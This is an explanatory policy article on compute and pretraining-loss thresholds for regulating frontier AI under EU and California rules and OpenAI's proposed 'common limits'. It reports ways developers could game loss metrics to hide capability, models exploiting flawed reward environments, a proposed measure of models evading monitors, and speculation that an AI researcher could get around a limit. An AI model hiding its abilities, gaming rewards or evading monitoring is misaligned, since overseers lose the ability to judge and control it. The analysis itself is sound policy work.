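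A much lower threshold applies if the outsider neither knows the original model's compute nor can estimate it. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines then set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. For a model like V3, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about $107,000 of reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore spare people who build on its model from this lower threshold by publishing its compute.

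Cursor used about 5.7 times as much compute to train Composer 2.5 as Moonshot had used for the starting model, which is 17 times the EU's one-third threshold. If the earlier guess about Kimi K2.5's size is right, the starting model was below 10²⁵ FLOP and Composer 2.5 ended up at about 3.8 × 10²⁵. Cursor's own training would then have taken the model past the EU's systemic-risk threshold but not California's.

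Repeated modifications could also escape the one-third test. Suppose three developers modify a model in turn, each adding 30% to the compute of the version it downloaded. The final version has 2.2 times the compute of the original. If regulators compare the compute each developer added only with that of the version it started from, none of them exceeds one third.

### Is a sum of FLOP still useful?

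Epoch AI set out the case against simply adding pretraining and post-training compute together in an article written with people from Google DeepMind, whose parent company has models that could be regulated. Their main example is o1, whose reasoning training took little compute but improved the model far more than the same amount of extra pretraining would have.

This could matter a good deal near a threshold. A developer might pretrain a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and use another 10% for reasoning training. The total would be 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over half the EU threshold of 10²⁵. If reasoning training improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, as Epoch AI estimated on some tests, the model would do as well on those tests as one pretrained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the threshold.

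Giving reinforcement learning a higher weight would not reliably fix this. In the example, each FLOP of reasoning training improved the model as much as 90 FLOP of pretraining. If a developer used equal compute for the two stages, a weight of 90 would count the model as having 91 times its pretraining compute. That would greatly exaggerate its ability if the returns to reinforcement learning fall as Ord expects. The right weight also depends on the task, so no single number would work for long.

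Regulators may not count some of the compute that makes a model capable. Epoch AI notes that they typically count a student model's training but not its teacher's. DistilBERT, an early language model made by distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but President Biden's now-defunct executive order on AI didn't. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this data took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget. Neither the EU nor the order covers the compute used for reward models, or the tools a company adds when it turns a model into a product.

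Distillation is the most serious gap for a released base model. An outsider who fine-tuned the $122 million base on 4 billion tokens of Kimi K3's answers would add about 10²² FLOP, or 0.015% of the base's pretraining compute. Even with the compute for generating the answers, the total would be far below a third.

Still, a threshold can be useful without measuring ability precisely. Epoch AI argues that compute can help identify which models deserve a closer look. Companies allocate most of their compute before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and every company can measure it in the same unit. Tests of ability don't offer any of these advantages to the same degree, but regulators can still require them for models above the threshold.

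The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's SB 53 may already be too high for individual models, and may work better for identifying companies. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that, including post-training, so the law doesn't treat them as frontier models if Anthropic counts compute the way the law does. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if a larger model, such as Mythos, exceeded the threshold.

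Better training methods will make the problem worse. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov supposes that Anthropic needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Fable 5 and that methods developed in 2026 cut that to about a third. On those guesses, the original model is well above California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but an equally capable successor would only just reach it.

California must review its definitions every year, and the state's technology department must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists factors for the review, including how easily a developer can tell whether the law covers it and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Both are reasons to keep some kind of compute count, even if the number changes.

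### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a different measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He therefore wants developers to compare models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss:

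perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.70 gives a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki suggests "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative abilities to emerge at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

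OpenAI could reach that range soon. Its best unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November. If the rate of improvement that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured for 2026 holds, OpenAI would get to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four.

One advantage of loss over a FLOP count is that it falls when a company finds a more efficient way to pretrain, even if its compute doesn't rise. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who prefers loss to compute for this reason. A FLOP count, however, includes reinforcement learning. If an outsider adds only reinforcement learning to a downloaded base model, the base's loss doesn't change, so no amount of that training would break a limit based on loss alone.

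Comparing companies is also difficult. According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, which would make Anthropic look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of this problem. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could assemble such a set fairly easily.

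### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the proposal on 4 December but named three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. One is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index. Pachocki had already acknowledged that his measure leaves out progress after pretraining.

Kaplan also argues, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), that a company could game the measure at almost no cost by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z assigns it zero probability, which makes its perplexity infinite on any text containing a Z, yet the model could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might find an unusual tokenizer or training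 objective harder to judge. They would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he says "may be a more dangerous path" (The Rupture Brief, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). Models learn to do whatever the environment rewards, even when the scoring is wrong. Anthropic has thousands of environments, and 凤凰网 reports the company's evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. That evidence makes Kaplan's worry credible, but it doesn't show that a model with a smaller base and more reinforcement learning would be more dangerous than one with a better base and the same flawed environments.

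How much a loss limit would slow progress depends on how far reinforcement learning can improve a fixed base model. If gains level off as they did in Khatri's experiments, companies would soon stop making much progress under the limit. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find a way around the limit. They cite no experiment that supports this, and nobody has published one on a frontier model.

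They favour the proposal anyway, because a limit on one stage would still gain time and companies could extend it later. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If the limit then ended, or someone stole the methods, AI ability could jump, so they would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms.

#### What Kaplan would measure

Kaplan wants companies to track three things alongside loss:

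- The overall ability of the finished model, using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- How well the model can evade systems that monitor it.
- How much AI is speeding up AI research.

Faisal reports that Kaplan would also put outside auditors inside the companies, because the most capable models are often unreleased. Pachocki's essay doesn't name anyone to check the numbers. The two positions are otherwise closer than the headlines suggested, because Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements".

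Testing the finished model catches gains from both stages, but only after the company has paid for the training and the model exists. Kaplan would combine his measures with a proposal from Amodei that addresses part of this problem. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research, and outside evaluators could test it during that time.

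In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would limit all the compute that a company spends on making its models more capable, at any stage, including the experiments that neither the EU nor California counts. Companies could use the rest of their compute for safety research or for giving outsiders access to their models. A company couldn't avoid the limit by moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but somebody would have to decide which work counts as safety research. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let companies get around the limit by relabeling their research.
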